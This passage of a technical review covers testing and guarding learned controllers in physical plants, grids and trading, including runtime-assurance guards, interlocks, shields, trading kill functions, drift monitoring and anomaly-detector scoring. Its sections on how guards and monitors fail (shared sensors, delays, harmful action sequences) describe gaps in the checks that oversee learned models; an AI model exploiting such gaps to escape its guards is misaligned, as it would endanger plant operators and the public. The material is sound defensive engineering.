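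Agyei and Sarhadi call its performance "comparable" to that of the conventional controllers, which is mostly fair. It eliminated the lasting error on all seven systems for which they report figures, but took longer to settle on five of them. On a small quadrotor, it took 5.55 seconds, compared with 4.05 for the conventional controller. The quadrotor was the only system they tested in hardware, where it followed changes in target altitude about as well as in simulation.

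The network did better than the conventional controllers when the team limited the commands in ways the network had not met in training. With a tight limit on the force applied to two masses joined by a spring, the conventional controller became unstable but the network kept tracking the target. This comparison probably overstates the network's advantage. The conventional controllers add up past errors, and when a limit prevents them from correcting an error, the sum keeps growing and later makes them overreact. Engineers have standard remedies for this, but these controllers seem to have lacked them.

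*How do Transformers Perform Low-Level Control In-Context?* (Smith, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests a harder task, in which a transformer has to balance a system whose masses and lengths it is not given, after observing how the system moves without control. The systems were a pole on a moving cart and an acrobot, a two-link arm with a motor only at the elbow. With the longest context, the transformer stabilised 86% of the cart systems, compared with 78% for a conventional controller designed for average masses and lengths. The gap was larger on acrobots, where the transformer stabilised 74% and the conventional controller 26%. An LSTM did at least as well as the transformer on acrobots within the training range. On acrobots outside that range, the transformer's success rate fell to 22%.

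The study also gives practical evidence of errors building up in a loop. The controller that stabilised 86% of the carts was trained on demonstrations in which the researchers had randomly disturbed the cart and pole near the balance point, so the data showed how the expert recovered. The same design trained on undisturbed demonstrations stabilised only 5%. An operator who trains a controller on records from a smoothly running plant may have the same problem, because the records contain few recoveries.

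The motor experiments at Analog Devices, a chip maker, used real equipment. In *Learning Nonlinear Systems In-Context* (2026), Jian, Dai and Yu pretrained a transformer on 18,000 synthetic systems and adapted it with a few examples from real motors. Given one recording from a motor, the transformer predicts the current needed for the motor to follow a desired speed. The table gives the error in the motor's speed when the target was a steady ramp.

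| Test | Tuned feedback controller | Physics-based prediction | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| New load, brushless motor | 1.36 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| New load, stepper motor | 1.74 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| New stepper motor | 1.91 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Motor driving a slide, new load | 3.64 | 1.70 | 1.13 |

The transformer matched the physics-based method on the new motor and clearly beat it on the slide, which is harder to model. These results provide little evidence about how errors build up in a loop, because the transformer calculates its signal in advance and, in the intended design, an ordinary feedback controller corrects the remaining error. This design is safer than giving the transformer full control, so an operator may prefer it.

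The next table shows how narrow the tests were.

| Study | Conditions tested | No tests reported |
|---|---|---|
| Agyei and Sarhadi | New target signals; limits on commands, noise and outside disturbances, each on one or two systems | Unseen plants; plants with several inputs or outputs; stuck sensors; a wrong tag |
| Smith and colleagues | Masses and lengths inside and outside the training range, in simulation | Physical equipment; faulty sensors; outside pushes during operation |
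| Jian and colleagues | One new motor; new loads between the lightest and heaviest used in training | Heavier loads; loads that change during a run; faulty sensors |

Agyei and Sarhadi also state that they have no formal guarantee of stability, even for the 25 systems the network was trained on.

### TradeFM's simulated market

Trading models have the same feedback problem, because a large order moves the price. The tester therefore needs a simulated market that reacts to the model's orders. If the tester replays yesterday's prices instead, a strategy that would have driven the price down can look profitable.

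In *TradeFM*, Kawawa-Beaudan, Sood and colleagues (2026) at J.P. Morgan describe a market simulator built around a transformer of the same name. The transformer has 524 million parameters and was pretrained on billions of orders and cancellations in more than 9,000 US stocks. It predicts the next market event, such as an order to sell 500 shares slightly above the current price. A separate program matches orders as an exchange does, taking the best price first and, at the same price, the earliest order first. This program updates the price and the list of outstanding orders, and TradeFM then predicts the next event from the new price level and the extended history. A tester could insert another model's orders into this loop.

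To check the market's realism, the team first replayed real orders through the matching program alone and compared the resulting trades with the historical ones. The correlation was 0.91 for the volumes traded and 0.98 for the number of trades needed to complete an order.

They then ran the whole loop and looked for three patterns that economists find in nearly all markets: extreme price changes are more common than in a bell curve, turbulent periods cluster together, and past price changes barely help predict the direction of the next one. The simulated market showed all three. A simple baseline that drew orders at random did not reproduce them in the same matching program, so the matching rules alone cannot produce the patterns.

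The team also measured the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of real and simulated price changes, where 0 is a perfect match. Over ten seconds, the gap was 0.013 for TradeFM and 0.039 for a Hawkes process, a standard statistical model in which each order makes further orders more likely. The Hawkes process did slightly better on the difference between the best buying and selling prices (0.218 against 0.238), and it also did better on the volume of buy orders. Kawawa-Beaudan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully separated the model's quality from the matching program's.

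The check most relevant to safety testing is also the weakest. The team added artificial orders at ten times the normal frequency, and the price fell when these were sell orders and rose when they were buy orders. The direction is right, but any program that matches orders would tend to produce it, because a large number of sell orders uses up the best offers to buy. The size of the fall and the speed of the recovery matter more for a stress test, and the team did not compare these with real events. The runs used to check realism were also short, at 1,024 events each, which is two to five minutes for a heavily traded stock. TradeFM therefore seems good enough to expose a trading model that misbehaves in ordinary conditions, but there is little evidence yet that it would behave like a real market in a crash.

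### Simulator errors and coverage

If a simulator shows a failure that the real system would not have, replaying the counterexample exposes the error. Kötz and colleagues' method uses such errors to improve its surrogate. In one of their successful cases, the formula predicted a margin of −2.13, and the replay gave −2.01. But if the simulator shows safe behaviour where the real system would fail, there is no counterexample to replay, and the error can go unnoticed. An operator can reduce this risk by also replaying some near misses and ordinary runs and comparing the whole trajectories. This doesn't help with anything the simulator leaves out, such as a valve that sticks when cold, unless one of the replays triggers it.

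A search that finds no failure is weak evidence of safety, even if the simulator is perfect. In Kundu and colleagues' tests, 2,000 random simulations of a cruise-control system produced no violation, yet both of their methods found a collision in all ten runs. Their decision-tree method failed to find a violation of the car's speed requirement, even though full throttle breaks it and FReaK needed an average of only 4.5 simulations to find a violation. An operator who had used only the decision tree might have concluded that the car was safe. Using several search methods with different strengths is therefore worth the extra computing time.

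The operator also needs to know how much of the input space the search covered. The car example has only ten input numbers, but trying ten values of each would take 10 billion simulations, or more than 300 years at one per second. A search runs a tiny fraction of these, mostly in regions where the margin looked low. If a search finds no failures, the report should therefore include the ranges and combinations tried, the number of simulations and the kinds of input the search could not represent. Formal verification can cover every case in a mathematical model, but Lee and colleagues note that it usually requires simplified models or tests of only part of the system.

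The operator also cannot use the number of failure-free runs in a search to estimate how often the system will fail, because the search did not sample inputs with the frequencies they have in service. Estimating a failure rate requires a separate set of random runs with realistic inputs, and the number of runs needed depends on how low a rate the safety argument has to support.

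## Limiting what the model's output can do

No search in simulation can show that a controller has no failures left, so if breaking a requirement would be serious, the operator also needs a guard outside the model to keep harmful commands from reaching the equipment. The guard does not need to send the model any input. To enforce "never above 8 bar", it compares the pressure and the proposed command with a limit, and changes or blocks the command if necessary. A forecaster outputs predictions rather than commands, so its guard has to act on the software that uses them.

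Guards range from a fixed cap on a valve to a simulation of a whole power grid. A guard that uses more information about the plant generally reduces performance less, but it depends more on that information being right.

Suppose a learned controller sets the inlet valve of a tank whose pressure must stay at or below 8 bar. With the valve fully open, the pressure rises by 0.2 bar per second. Closing the valve as fast as possible reduces that rate by 0.02 bar per second every second. Stopping the rise from fully open therefore takes 10 seconds, during which the pressure climbs another 1 bar. In general, if the pressure is rising at r bar per second when the valve starts closing at its fastest, it climbs another r²/0.04 bar before it stops.

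### Range and rate limits

The simplest guard replaces any command outside a permitted range with the nearest command inside it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) calls this clamping. To set the range, the operator needs to know only what the equipment can tolerate.

The operator could cap the tank's valve at half open, which halves the rate at which the pressure rises. But the tank would still pass 8 bar, only later, because the cap limits the command and not the pressure. Range limits work well when a single command does the damage, such as a current that burns out a motor, and poorly when the harm builds up over many commands. The cap also applies all the time, so the tank fills at half speed even when it is nearly empty.

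A rate limit restricts how quickly the command can change, which protects equipment from sudden jolts and gives other safeguards time to act. The operator should usually set it separately for each direction, because slowing the opening of the inlet valve is harmless but slowing its closing could delay an emergency stop. The model's next context should contain the valve's actual position, not the position the model requested. Otherwise the data will make the plant seem unresponsive to commands.

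### Independent interlocks

An interlock prevents two conditions from occurring together. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a lift whose doors cannot open while it is moving. On the tank, an interlock could close the valve whenever the pressure is above a threshold. The interlock should have its own pressure switch and its own way of closing the valve, so a fault in the computer running the model cannot disable it.

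To choose the threshold, the operator must know how fast the pressure can rise and how long the valve takes to stop it. Here the worst case adds 1 bar, so the threshold must be 7 bar. The tank can therefore never run above 7 bar, even when it is filling so slowly that triggering the valve at 7.9 bar would be safe. Many interlocks also stop the whole process until a person restarts it.

### Runtime assurance with a fallback controller

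*Runtime assurance* means that a simpler, trusted component checks a complex one and overrides it when needed. Its best-known form is the *Simplex architecture*, which has a high-performance controller that nobody has verified, a simple fallback controller that somebody has, and a monitor that chooses between them. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives a version of the rule that the monitor applies at each step:

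- If the learned controller's command would leave the plant in a safe state one step later, send that command.
- Otherwise, send the fallback controller's command.

A state within the limits is safe only if the fallback can keep the plant within them from then on. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car that is two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit the wall, but no controller can prevent it from doing so. For the tank, with a fallback that closes the valve as fast as possible, the safe states are those with p + r²/0.04 ≤ 8, where p is the pressure and r is its rate of rise.

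The operator can work out the safe states in advance or have the monitor simulate the fallback at every step. Working them out in advance makes the monitor fast, but it is very hard for complicated plants and often leaves out many safe states. Simulating the fallback is easier and adapts better when the plant changes, but the prediction becomes less accurate the further ahead it goes. Either way, the operator needs a good model of how the plant behaves under the fallback, but not of how the learned controller works.

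The guard's guarantee holds whatever the learned controller does, so the operator can install a new version of the model without verifying the guard again. This is the main reason to use a guard with foundation models. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. Hobbs and colleagues add that runtime assurance increases confidence in safety but does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

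In the best example of runtime assurance in service, the unverified controller is a human pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 monitors the aircraft's path and, if a crash is imminent, rolls the wings level and pulls up. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000. Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

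The developers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. One pilot indicated that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. To find out how late the system could act, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The resulting design criterion required a recovery to begin with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. Plant operators face the same problem, since staff may well disconnect a guard that keeps stopping production for no visible reason.

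In the Simplex architecture, the learned controller can use only those states from which the fallback is known to recover, so a weak fallback tightly restricts even a good controller. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, loosen this restriction for mobile robots by switching among several verified fallback controllers according to the circumstances. Their system remained safe when they injected faults and when the main controller was trained by imitation.

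Rapid switching between the learned controller and the fallback can also wear out equipment. The usual remedy is to keep the fallback in control until a separate condition holds, such as the pressure falling to 7 bar, but the learned controller then runs for less of the time.

A controlled system can stay within its limits and still fail to finish its job. For example, a robot may brake correctly for every obstacle but run out of charge halfway. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most of the guards used to enforce such limits check for collisions and similar local dangers, but not whether the vehicle can still reach its checkpoints with its remaining resources.

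### Control barrier functions

A fallback controller replaces the model's command completely. A guard based on a *control barrier function* instead makes the smallest correction that keeps the plant safe. The function, h, assigns a number to each state of the plant. It is positive in the safe states, zero at their edge and negative outside them. For the tank, while the pressure is rising, h can be the headroom that would remain if the valve began closing now:

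h = 8 − p − r²/0.04

At 7 bar and a rise of 0.1 bar per second, the headroom is 0.75 bar. The barrier condition is

dh/dt ≥ −α × h

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number that the operator chooses. If α is 0.5 per second, the headroom may shrink by at most half of itself per second. With 0.75 bar left, it may shrink by up to 0.375 bar per second, and with 0.1 bar left, by only 0.05. At zero headroom, it may not shrink at all. Hobbs and colleagues cite the theorem behind this last requirement, due to Nagumo, which under some technical conditions states that a plant starting in the safe states stays there exactly when h never falls at their edge.

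At each step, the guard calculates which commands satisfy the condition and sends the one closest to the model's command. In words, the guarantee is that a plant that starts in a safe state will never leave the safe states, whatever the model outputs. It depends on four assumptions:

- The plant model correctly predicts how each command changes h.
- The measurements of the plant's state are accurate.
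- In every safe state, the equipment can carry out at least one command that satisfies the condition.
- The guard recalculates often enough that h cannot change much in between.

The third assumption is easy to break by choosing the wrong function. With h = 8 − p, a tank at 7.99 bar would count as safe even if its pressure was rising by 0.2 bar per second, too fast for any valve command to keep it from exceeding 8 bar.

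The table shows the pressure at which each guard would first act on the tank if the model held the rate of rise constant.

| Rate of rise (bar per second) | Interlock | Fallback controller | Barrier function, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7.00 | 7.94 | 7.84 |
| 0.10 | 7.00 | 7.75 | 7.55 |
| 0.20 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 6.60 |

The fallback and the barrier function allow higher pressures when the rise is slow because they account for how fast the pressure is rising. The barrier function acts earlier than the fallback but closes the valve gradually at first, whereas the fallback closes it as fast as possible. A larger α delays the correction and makes it more abrupt. The operator would still want an independent interlock behind either guard. Keeping the current interlock at 7 bar would cancel most of the guards' benefit, so the plant would need a faster shut-off valve that could safely be triggered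 later.

Researchers differ on which safety mechanisms cause rapid switching. Hobbs and colleagues associate it with fallback controllers and describe barrier-based guards as smooth, while Jäger and colleagues list "chattering" as a drawback of safety filters that calculate each correction by optimisation. The effect probably depends on the implementation, so an operator should test for it on the actual equipment.

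Finding h is the larger obstacle. For a tank it takes one line of algebra, but Hobbs and colleagues note that the methods for finding safe sets generally do not scale to complex systems with many variables. A power grid is one such system, because opening a single power line changes the flow on many others.

### Shields that simulate an action

A *shield* tests a proposed action and blocks or replaces it if it would break a limit. On a power grid, the shield can copy the current state into a simulator, try the action there and check the resulting line loads. The operator needs an accurate grid model and up-to-date measurements, but doesn't need a formula for the safe states.

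*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, April 2026) tested such a shield in Grid2Op, a simulator for grid control. The study used small networks trained by reinforcement learning, not foundation models. At each step, the policy could disconnect one power line or do nothing. The shield simulated the action one step ahead and blocked it if any line would exceed 98% of its thermal limit. According to the appendix, the system did nothing when an action was blocked, but the main text describes a search for the most similar safe action.

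Malik compared a plain policy with a two-level one, in which the upper level chooses broader goals and the lower level carries them out. The table shows the results on a 14-bus grid, where each run ended after 200 steps or when the grid failed.

| Controller | Normal running: steps survived | Normal running: peak line load | After a line outage: steps survived | After a line outage: peak line load | After a line outage: actions blocked per run |
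|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy | 164 | 92% | 50 | 121% | no shield |
| Plain policy with shield | 188 | 89% | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level policy with shield | not reported | not reported | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield is a simple check, but it more than tripled the plain policy's survival time after an outage. Malik calls safety a "runtime invariant" in this design, but lines still reached 114% of their limits with the shield on, probably because the outage itself overloads lines and doing nothing leaves them overloaded. A shield that only rejects actions can stop a policy from making things worse, but it cannot supply a corrective action that the policy has not proposed.

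The two-level policy did best, but its shield intervened only about once in four runs. Most of the improvement over the plain policy therefore seems to come from the two-level policy rather than the shield. Malik reports no outage test of the two-level policy without the shield, so the shield's separate contribution during outages is unknown.

Malik then ran the policies, with no further training, on a larger grid with 59 lines. All versions survived all 200 steps, including the plain policy without a shield, so this test can't show whether the shield helps a grid survive. The shield lowered the two-level policy's peak line load from 98% to 87%. But it blocked 12.4 actions per run, compared with 0.25 on the small grid, which suggests that the policy suited the new grid less well. Malik doesn't explain how a network with one output per possible line disconnection could run on a grid with more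 lines. The paper still contains a note about inserting the charts, which is a reason for some caution about its numbers.

An action can keep every line within its limit at the next step and still lead to an overload that nobody can prevent later. Looking only one step ahead misses this, just as checking only whether the car has hit the wall misses a crash that has become unavoidable. Malik names longer simulations as future work for this reason.

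The shield in these tests also had an unrealistic advantage, because it made its predictions with the simulator's own model of the grid. In *TwinGridShield*, Rafy (2026) measured what happens when the guard's model is wrong. This guard also simulates each action, using the DC approximation, and releases it only if the grid stays connected and within its limits. Rafy designed the guard for language-model agents and tested it on actions proposed by a random program, but the check depends only on the action's effect on the grid, so it would work the same way for a numerical model.

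When its model was correct, the guard accepted none of 421 unsafe actions. This only confirms that the software works as written, because the test used the same model to determine which actions were unsafe. Rafy then changed the real loads or line ratings without updating the guard. The table shows the share of unsafe actions the guard then accepted.

| Size of the error | Each load wrong by up to this much | Real line ratings this much below the guard's |
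|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 16.9% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 30.1% |

Errors in the ratings did much more harm than errors in the individual loads because the rating errors were all in the same direction, while the load errors partly cancelled out. An operator should therefore check first for errors that affect every line together, such as using cool-weather ratings in a heat wave. Lowering all the guard's ratings by 20% would remove the risk in the worst ratings case Rafy tested, but the grid would lose a fifth of its permitted line capacity whenever the original ratings were right.

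Rafy also proves that no released action can violate the guard's limits if the guard's model predicts exactly, every command passes through the guard, and the equipment carries out only released commands. The last two conditions depend on how the operator has connected the equipment, and both would fail if, for example, a maintenance laptop could open a breaker directly.

### Trading controls

Unlike a power grid, a market has no model that reliably predicts how it will respond to an order, and simulators such as TradeFM have not been shown to behave realistically in a crash. Trading rules therefore rely mostly on fixed limits and interlocks. The EU's main requirements are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016 supplementing Directive 2014/65/EU* (2016), usually known as RTS 6. They apply to investment firms that trade by algorithm, whether or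 not the algorithm is a learned model.

*Pre-trade controls* check an order before it reaches an exchange. Price collars block orders outside a set price range, and other limits block orders of unusually large value or volume. A message limit restricts how many orders, changes and cancellations the firm can send. RTS 6 also requires a throttle that disables a trading system after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee turns it back on. Before using a new algorithm, the firm must limit how many instruments the algorithm can trade, how many exchanges it can use, how many orders it can send and what positions it can build.

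A *kill function* lets the firm immediately cancel any or all unexecuted orders. It does not undo completed trades, so the firm may be left with a large position still to sell. RTS 6 separately requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market. Exchanges have their own safeguards. The rules reproduced by Better Regulation include a limit on each member's orders per second and a second kill function.

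Every year, firms must also test whether their systems and controls can handle twice the peak message count and twice the peak trading volume of the previous six months. This shows whether the controls keep working under heavy traffic, but not whether the model's orders make sense. The test is also easier after a quiet six months, and a sudden crisis could then exceed the load that was tested.

Such controls can fail, as they did at Citigroup's London business on 2 May 2022. A trader meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but entered one worth $444 billion, according to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA, 2024). Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of the order but let $189 billion through to an algorithm that sells gradually over the day. The algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed the error and cancelled the rest. The sales coincided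 with a sharp fall in some Nordic shares (LBC, *Regulators fine Citigroup after £1.1bn of equities sold in ‘fat-finger’ error*, 2024).

No learned model was involved, but pre-trade controls should stop an order like this whoever or whatever produces it. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), from Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, describes why they did not:

- The desk had no fixed limit on the total value of a basket, although Citigroup's New York desk did. The limit for each share in the basket was $2 billion, which Citigroup later cut to $250 million.
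- The order set off 711 alerts in a single window that showed 18 at a time. The trader could dismiss the ones that allowed an override without reading them all.
- Citigroup had loosened a control on price movements from 5% to 15% during the market turbulence of March 2020 and had not tightened it again.
- One monitoring team did not react to 284 alerts about large orders. Another raised the alarm 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

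The Nordic flash crash led the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and national regulators to review pre-trade controls across the EU in 2024. They found that most firms had such controls but that practices differed and were "not always robust". ESMA responded with non-binding guidance in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026). ESMA considers hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, mandatory and strongly recommends soft blocks, which warn the trader at a lower threshold. It also advises that overriding a soft block should take some active effort, such as entering the order again.

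ESMA notes that neither RTS 6 nor the directive behind it specifically addresses AI. It recommends that firms cover their use of AI in the yearly self-assessment that RTS 6 requires, and consider the risks of AI-generated trading signals when they set pre-trade controls. It says firms should consider testing again after certain changes, such as retraining a machine-learning component. ESMA also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

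ESMA expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, which is harder with a purely numerical model. A firm can explain exactly why a hard block stopped an order, so well-designed controls may be easier to defend to a regulator than the model.

### How guards fail

A guard that shares a sensor with the model can fail at the same time as the model. Suppose the tank's only pressure sensor reads 0.5 bar too low. The fallback takes over when the sensor shows 7.75 bar, but the real pressure is then 8.25 bar. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that ordinary redundancy remains vulnerable to such shared faults, and that different algorithms or kinds of sensor reduce them. A second copy of the same software does not help if the fault is in the software. *GURU* (2026) cites shared software faults as the main concern about common-cause failures in digital nuclear controls,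 where the established defence is to use different designs.

Bad data can also make the guard dangerous. With a faulty navigation unit, Auto GCAS could roll an aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. It therefore checks its inputs and does not activate if a system it depends on has failed. A plant guard needs similar checks, but the operator also has to decide what happens while the guard is off. Usually the learned controller should not keep running the plant alone.

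A guard with correct readings can still act too late. If the tank's monitor gets a reading only every 5 seconds, the pressure can be just under 7.75 bar at one reading and 8.25 at the next. The valve then needs time to close, so the pressure peaks at about 8.5 bar. Switching at 7.25 bar would allow for the delay. Some operators may prefer to switch when the model's own uncertainty passes a threshold found in testing, but *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* stresses that such a threshold is not a formal guarantee. The threshold would be a particularly weak safeguard for a forecaster whose stated ranges are too narrow.

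The fallback may also have stopped working since it was verified. A good guard rarely has to act, so a stuck valve or a worn brake can go unnoticed for a long time. An incident at Citigroup in 2021 showed that some trading controls could be turned off by accident and stay off unnoticed for months. The operator should therefore trigger the fallback deliberately at regular intervals, a practice that functional-safety standards also cover, and check it again after any change to the plant. The operator should also test it from difficult starting points, because a fallback that takes no action is safe on a healthy grid but may be useless after an outage.

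Finally, a guard that limits each action can still allow actions that together do harm. Trading algorithms often split a large order into small ones, each of which may pass a size limit. ESMA therefore expects firms to limit the original order and the running total too, which also catches an algorithm stuck in a loop. Rafy's guard checks one action at a time, and its tests did not cover harmful sequences of actions.

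The same can happen when many guards work separately. Suppose 400 car chargers each have a learned controller and a cap of 7 kW. The chargers can all obey their caps and still draw a total of 2.8 MW through a transformer rated for 2 MW. Preventing this requires a guard that measures the transformer's total load and can reduce the charging.

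## Monitoring the model in operation

A guard can stop a harmful output, but it does not show whether the model has become less reliable since its tests. Reliability can fall even if the model stays the same, for example when a meter slowly loses accuracy, a factory on the feeder adds a night shift, or heat pumps replace gas boilers. Engineers call this *drift*, a change over time in the data or the process that makes earlier test results less valid. Monitoring has to detect both drift and sudden faults without raising so many false alarms that staff stop reading them.

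### What to watch

| Signal | What it tends to reveal first | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A failed sensor or data link; conditions outside the operating envelope | At once |
| Outputs | A software fault, a wrong unit or an unannounced change of model | At once |
| Guard interventions | A controller that no longer suits the plant | In hours or days |
| Residuals | An inaccurate sensor, altered equipment or false data | Once the measurement arrives |
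| Operator overrides | Something that staff know and the data do not contain, such as a planned closure | In days |
| Calibration | Forecast ranges that have become too narrow or too wide | In weeks |

A *residual* is the difference between the predicted and measured values. For a day-ahead forecast, it can't be computed until a day after the forecast is made. The operator can get an earlier warning by also running the model one step ahead, but this doesn't replace checking the forecast horizon in use, because a model can be well calibrated seconds ahead and badly wrong half an hour ahead.

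The time needed to check calibration depends on how small a change the operator wants to catch. Suppose 10% of outcomes should exceed the 0.9 quantile, and the operator wants an alarm if that share moves by more than 3 percentage points. With 400 independent outcomes, the share will move that far by chance about one time in 20. Collecting 400 hourly outcomes takes nearly 17 days, but the check will take longer in practice because hourly errors are not independent.

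Counts of guard interventions are quicker to interpret. If a guard normally intervenes once a week, five interventions in one week should happen by chance only about once in five years. Counts of overrides are harder to interpret, because a fall may mean that the forecasts have improved or that staff have stopped checking them.

### Residual thresholds and cumulative-sum charts

The simplest monitor sets off an alarm when a residual is unusually large. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Sylligardos, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an anomaly score's mean plus three standard deviations as a typical threshold. If residuals are normally distributed, a healthy sensor's residual exceeds this threshold about once in 740 readings. Real residuals often have more extreme values. If they follow a double-exponential distribution with the same standard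 deviation, the threshold produces about five times as many false alarms.

For several sensors at once, the monitor can combine the residuals into one number:

g = rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r

Here r is the list of residuals, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each one varies and how they vary together. If the sensors' errors are unrelated, g is the sum of each residual squared and divided by its variance. If the residuals are also normally distributed with an average of zero, g follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the threshold for any false-alarm rate. For three sensors and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the threshold is 12.8.

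Both tests judge each moment separately, so they are slow to find a small, lasting error. A *cumulative-sum chart* adds the errors up:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + r(t)/σ − k)

S starts at zero, and σ is the residual's standard deviation in normal operation. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a limit h. The allowance k, often 0.5, makes S drift back to zero while the sensor is working properly. A second sum with the sign of r reversed detects errors in the other direction.

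If a meter starts to read one standard deviation too high, each reading has a 2.3% chance of exceeding the three-sigma threshold, so the alarm takes an average of 44 readings. The cumulative sum grows by about 0.5 per reading and, with h at 5, sets off the alarm after about 10 readings. The cumulative sum also has a slightly lower false-alarm rate than the threshold. The simple threshold is faster for a sudden jump of five standard deviations, nearly always reacting to the first reading, so it makes sense to run both.

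The chart assumes that residuals on a healthy plant are independent, with a known average and spread. Hourly forecast errors are rarely independent. If the correlation between errors one hour apart is 0.5 and halves with each further hour, the standard deviation of their sum over a long period is about 1.7 times what the chart assumes, and false alarms become much more common. The operator can raise h, or set it by running the chart on a year of fault-free records.

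### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction*, which can also attach error rates to learned STL formulas, removes the need to assume a normal distribution. The operator collects n past errors from a period without faults, sorts them by size, and sets the threshold at the error with rank

m = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

where α is the false-alarm rate the operator will accept. With 99 past errors and α at 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest. A new error from a healthy plant then exceeds it with a probability of at most 10%, whatever the shape of the distribution. A rate of 0.1% needs at least 999 past errors, because with fewer the required rank is higher than n.

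The guarantee requires the errors to be *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank among the old ones. In a time series, the order usually matters. For example, 999 hourly errors collected in spring cover only six weeks and don't include a heat wave. If the errors are normally distributed and become twice as large in summer, a 10% false-alarm rate rises to 41%.

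When errors in neighbouring hours are dependent, the alarm threshold is less reliable even if the season stays the same. If errors tend to last for a day, 999 hours of data contain about as much information as 42 independent observations, so the threshold may be far from its proper level. False alarms also arrive in clusters, so staff may see none for three weeks and then 20 in a day.

One remedy is to keep adjusting the threshold. With α at 1%, the monitor raises it by 99 small steps after each error that exceeds it and lowers it by one step after each error that does not. As long as the errors stay within some fixed range, the share that exceeds the threshold settles at 1% in the long run, whatever order they come in. But the threshold adapts to a slowly failing sensor as well as to a change of season. An operator who uses this method should also keep a fixed ceiling, taken from the written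 requirement.

### How many alarms are real

A false-alarm rate that sounds low can still overwhelm control-room staff. Suppose a plant checks 500 sensors every minute, or 720,000 checks a day. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, staff get 720 false alarms a day. If there is one real fault a day and the monitor catches it 90% of the time, they get an average of 0.9 real alarms a day, so about one alarm in 800 is real. CISA advises operators to make this comparison by weighing false positives against the base rate of true ones.

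EEMUA 191, a guide to control-room alarms from an association of engineering equipment users, rates an average of one alarm per operator every ten minutes as very likely to be acceptable, and one every two minutes as likely to be over-demanding. The monitor's 720 false alarms a day average one every two minutes, and the plant's ordinary alarms would add to that. The ISA-18.2 standard similarly treats about 150 alarms a day as acceptable and 300 as the most an operator can manage.

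There are three common ways to reduce the number, each with its own cost.

- **A higher threshold.** Cutting false alarms to one a day means moving the threshold from 3.1 to 4.7 standard deviations, if residuals are normal. A fault that the old threshold caught 90% of the time would then trigger only 37% of the time on a single reading. If residuals are double-exponential, the higher threshold still gives about 470 false alarms a day.
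- **Waiting for a second reading.** If errors are independent, requiring two high readings in a row cuts the false alarms to 0.7 a day. But if half of all false alarms last into the next minute, 360 remain.
- **One combined test.** Testing all 500 residuals together with g needs only 1,440 checks a day, which gives 1.4 false alarms. A single faulty sensor then has to be about 10 standard deviations out before the test is likely to notice, and the alarm does not identify the sensor.

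Combining sensors in small groups, such as all those on one pump, is probably the best compromise between monitoring each sensor separately and combining them all. Operators can then trace an alarm to a piece of equipment, and a fault in one sensor is less likely to be hidden by normal readings from the others.

### Judging a detector

Developers usually advertise anomaly detectors with scores on public benchmarks, and for years those scores meant little. In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) found four problems with the popular datasets. Many anomalies are trivial to find. Some series contain far too many anomalies, with more than half the test data marked as abnormal. Some labels are wrong. Anomalies also tend to come near the end of a series, because many recordings stop when the machine breaks. A detector can therefore score well by always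 flagging the last readings.

On the first problem, they found that a single line of code solved 316 of the 367 series in Yahoo's benchmark (86%). For more than half of all the series, that line only had to flag any jump larger than a fixed number. They chose the settings for each series by a search that used the answers, so 86% is not a fair score for a detector. But the result does show that a high score on these data is little evidence that a complicated detector works well.

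The scoring method was more flawed than the data. Under *point adjustment*, a detector that flags at least one reading within an anomaly gets credit for detecting all of that anomaly's readings. Suppose a record has 1,000 readings, 100 of which form one long anomaly, and a program flags 5% of readings at random. It will flag about 5 readings inside the anomaly and 45 outside, for an ordinary F1 score of 0.07. Point adjustment counts all 100 anomalous readings as detected, which raises the score to 0.82.

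Point adjustment has a reasonable basis, since staff need only one alarm per fault, but it counts a found anomaly 100 times and each false alarm once. If the anomaly is also counted once, the random program scores 0.04. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) cites a finding that random guessing could beat the best published models under point adjustment.

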